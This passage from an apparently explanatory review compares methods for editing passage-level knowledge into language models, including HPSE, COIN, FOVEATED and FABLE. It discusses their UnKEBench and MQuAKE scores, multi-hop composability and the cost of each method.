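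The gains by position fit the explanation less well. If FOVEATED corrected a problem that grows along the passage, it should help later facts most, but the average gain from the fifth question onward was about 6 points, comparable to the gain for the second to fourth questions. The method may instead make the edit more robust to any change of context, and it doesn't appear to remove the decline.

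### Using the facts: composability

A natural question might also combine two facts. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (August 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced the term "composability" for the ability both to answer questions about the separate facts in an edited passage and to combine facts to answer multi-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues also make the editing prompts less similar to the test questions. UnKEBench's editing question about George Rankin asks for his occupation, which gives the editor the passage's topic. They replace such questions with a general instruction, such as "introduce X", arguing that people who request an edit may not list every fact that has changed. For multi-hop questions, they turn each edit in a corrected version of MQuAKE into its own passage and apply the two to four edits in each request together.

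A judging model graded the answers on UnKEBench, and MQuAKE's own procedure graded the rest. With seven editors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were:

| Editor | UnKEBench: question about the whole passage | Single facts | Variety of answers | MQuAKE: single facts | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19.2 | 15.3 | 88.3 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 35.5 | 29.6 | 86.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| AnyEdit | 36.3 | 30.6 | 83.2 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
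| UnKE | 34.0 | 25.3 | 87.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| COIN, reimplemented | 71.0 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 43.9 | 10.7 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 36.6 | 23.1 | 84.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| LoRA | 64.1 | 46.6 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 32.0 |

On UnKEBench, the best score is 53 per cent for single facts and 32 per cent for multi-hop questions. Models edited with AnyEdit or UnKE recite passages well in those methods' own tests but do poorly here, even on the question about the whole passage. That question no longer matches the instruction used for the edit, and much of their earlier success therefore depended on the match.

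COIN's 53 per cent is also less impressive than it looks. One UnKEBench passage describes Elvin Penner, a songwriter who has written hits for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. When asked which artists he has written for, the COIN-edited model recites the whole passage. A lenient judge could accept this because it contains the answer, but the user has to find it. The "variety" column shows how much the model's answers to different questions differ, and a low score suggests that the model recites the same text each time. On Llama 3.1, COIN scored 73.4 per cent on single facts, but its variety was only 17.4.

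Liu and colleagues give a multi-hop example in which a request contains two false edits. One passage makes Christian Science the religion of Louis XV, and the other makes Ibn Saud the founder of Christian Science. The model has to name the founder of the religion that Louis XV practised. After editing with AnyEdit, it writes about French Catholicism and the Jansenist movement, as though neither edit had happened. With LoRA, it correctly identifies the religion as Christian Science but says an invented "Parisian mystic" founded it.

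A model may score low on multi-hop questions because it is missing one of the facts, rather than because it can't combine them. If requests with two, three and four edits are equally common, and the model recalls each fact independently, LoRA's 73.3 per cent on single facts would give it every fact it needs for about 41 per cent of the questions. It answers 32 per cent. For COIN, the same calculation gives 10.5 per cent, almost exactly its score. On Llama 3.1, however, COIN recalls 75.7 per cent of the single facts, which should allow it to answer about 45 per cent of the questions, but it answers only 12.0 per cent because it fails to connect the facts it has.

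### HPSE: a teacher that has read the passage

Liu and colleagues blame these failures on training the model only on a fixed text. In their method, HPSE, the edited model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward those of a teacher model. The teacher is the original model with the passage in its prompt, so the method needs no outside model.

Pure self-training of this kind has a problem at the start, when the model doesn't yet know the passage. Its answer to "introduce Elvin Penner" may describe somebody else, and the teacher can't usefully correct an answer that is unrelated to the facts in the passage.

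HPSE therefore lets the teacher write some of the tokens. If $y^*$ is the teacher's preferred next token, $\pi^*$ the teacher's probabilities and $\pi_\theta$ the edited model's, the teacher steps in when

$$\log \pi^*(y^*) - \log \pi_\theta(y^*) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^*(y^*) > \kappa .$$

The edited model continues by itself unless it is about to miss the token and the teacher is confident in that token. The training loss also includes the ordinary loss on the passage.

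A theorem in the paper explains why this helps most with longer facts. Where the first condition holds, the edited model gives the right token a probability of at most $e^{-\tau}$. The chance that it writes $j$ such tokens in a row unaided is at most $e^{-\tau j}$, so it almost never finishes a long unfamiliar name. With the teacher's help, it reaches every token and learns from each. In practice, the teacher wrote 26.8 per cent of the tokens in the first round and 1.7 per cent after three rounds.

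Liu and colleagues added HPSE to LoRA and to fine-tuning on four models, and the average score on both benchmarks rose in every case. With LoRA on Qwen2.5, accuracy on UnKEBench's single facts rose from 46.6 to 58.5 per cent, and multi-hop accuracy rose from 32.0 to 54.7 per cent. The model now answers "Ibn Saud" to the question about Louis XV's religion. Its single-fact accuracy on MQuAKE rose to 83.2 per cent. By the calculation above, that would allow it to answer about 58 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, so much of the improvement could come from better recall of each fact. Adding HPSE to fine-tuning raised multi-hop accuracy much less, by an average of 2.3 points across the four models.

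HPSE reduces recital in individual cases, such as the question about Penner, but not in general for LoRA on Qwen2.5, where variety fell from 63.2 to 61.5. An ablation on a subset of UnKEBench suggests that the loss on the passage is the cause. Self-training without that loss had the highest variety, 72.3, and still raised single-fact accuracy from 47.8 to 56.6 per cent. Adding the loss increased accuracy further but reduced variety to 62.0. With the passage loss in place, the teacher's interventions barely changed single-fact accuracy (62.6 per cent without them and 62.5 with them) but added 3.4 points on multi-hop questions.

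### Comparing the remedies

FABLE is the only remedy that needs an outside model to write questions. The others work from the passage and the model being edited.

| Remedy | Text from an outside model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| FABLE | GPT-4o writes questions, answers and rewordings | About 357 seconds per edit on Llama 3, compared with 34 for UnKE |
| COIN | None | Further passes through the model for the short windows |
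| FOVEATED | None | New shifts at every step, and a second stage for UnKE and μKE |
| HPSE | None | The model writes a new answer in each round, while the original model reads the passage |

Wu and colleagues describe FOVEATED's overhead as moderate. Editing can also impair the model's other abilities. In tests by Liu and colleagues, HPSE hardly changed the model's MMLU accuracy, but Llama 3.1 scored 35.0 per cent with their version of COIN, compared with 67.6 per cent after fine-tuning.

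No paper compares all four remedies. Wu and colleagues left FABLE out because it learns from extra questions, and Liu and colleagues excluded it for a similar reason. But two of the papers tested UnKE on the same UnFine passages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got similar results, which allows a rough comparison. ROUGE-L on single facts from UnKEBench was:

| Editor | Tested by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
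| UnKE | Wang | 22.5 |
| UnKE | Wu | 24.8 |
| UnKE with FOVEATED | Wu | 29.7 |
| FABLE | Wang | 38.3 |
| LoRA | Wu | 40.8 |
| LoRA with FOVEATED | Wu | 53.4 |

For an editor like UnKE, GPT-4o's questions help more than shifted positions. But plain LoRA, which uses neither, does slightly better than FABLE, so the choice of editor may matter more than the remedy added to it. Wang and colleagues didn't test LoRA. The only fine-tuning they tested was FT-L, which Xiong and colleagues had shown to fail because of its loss. However, LoRA did worse than fine-tuning one layer when Zhou and colleagues trained on passages without a question.

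All these scores are far below those of a model that can read the passage. In Deng and colleagues' tests, in-context editing answered about 94 per cent of UnKEBench's single-fact questions correctly, although with an older model and a different scoring method. The best result for LoRA with HPSE on Qwen2.5 is 58.5 per cent, and HPSE's teacher is a model with the passage in its prompt. The gap is wider when edits accumulate. After 50 successive edit requests from MQuAKE on Qwen3-8B, LoRA with HPSE averaged 10.4 per cent over single-fact and multi-hop questions, and the best editor without HPSE averaged about 5.5 per cent.
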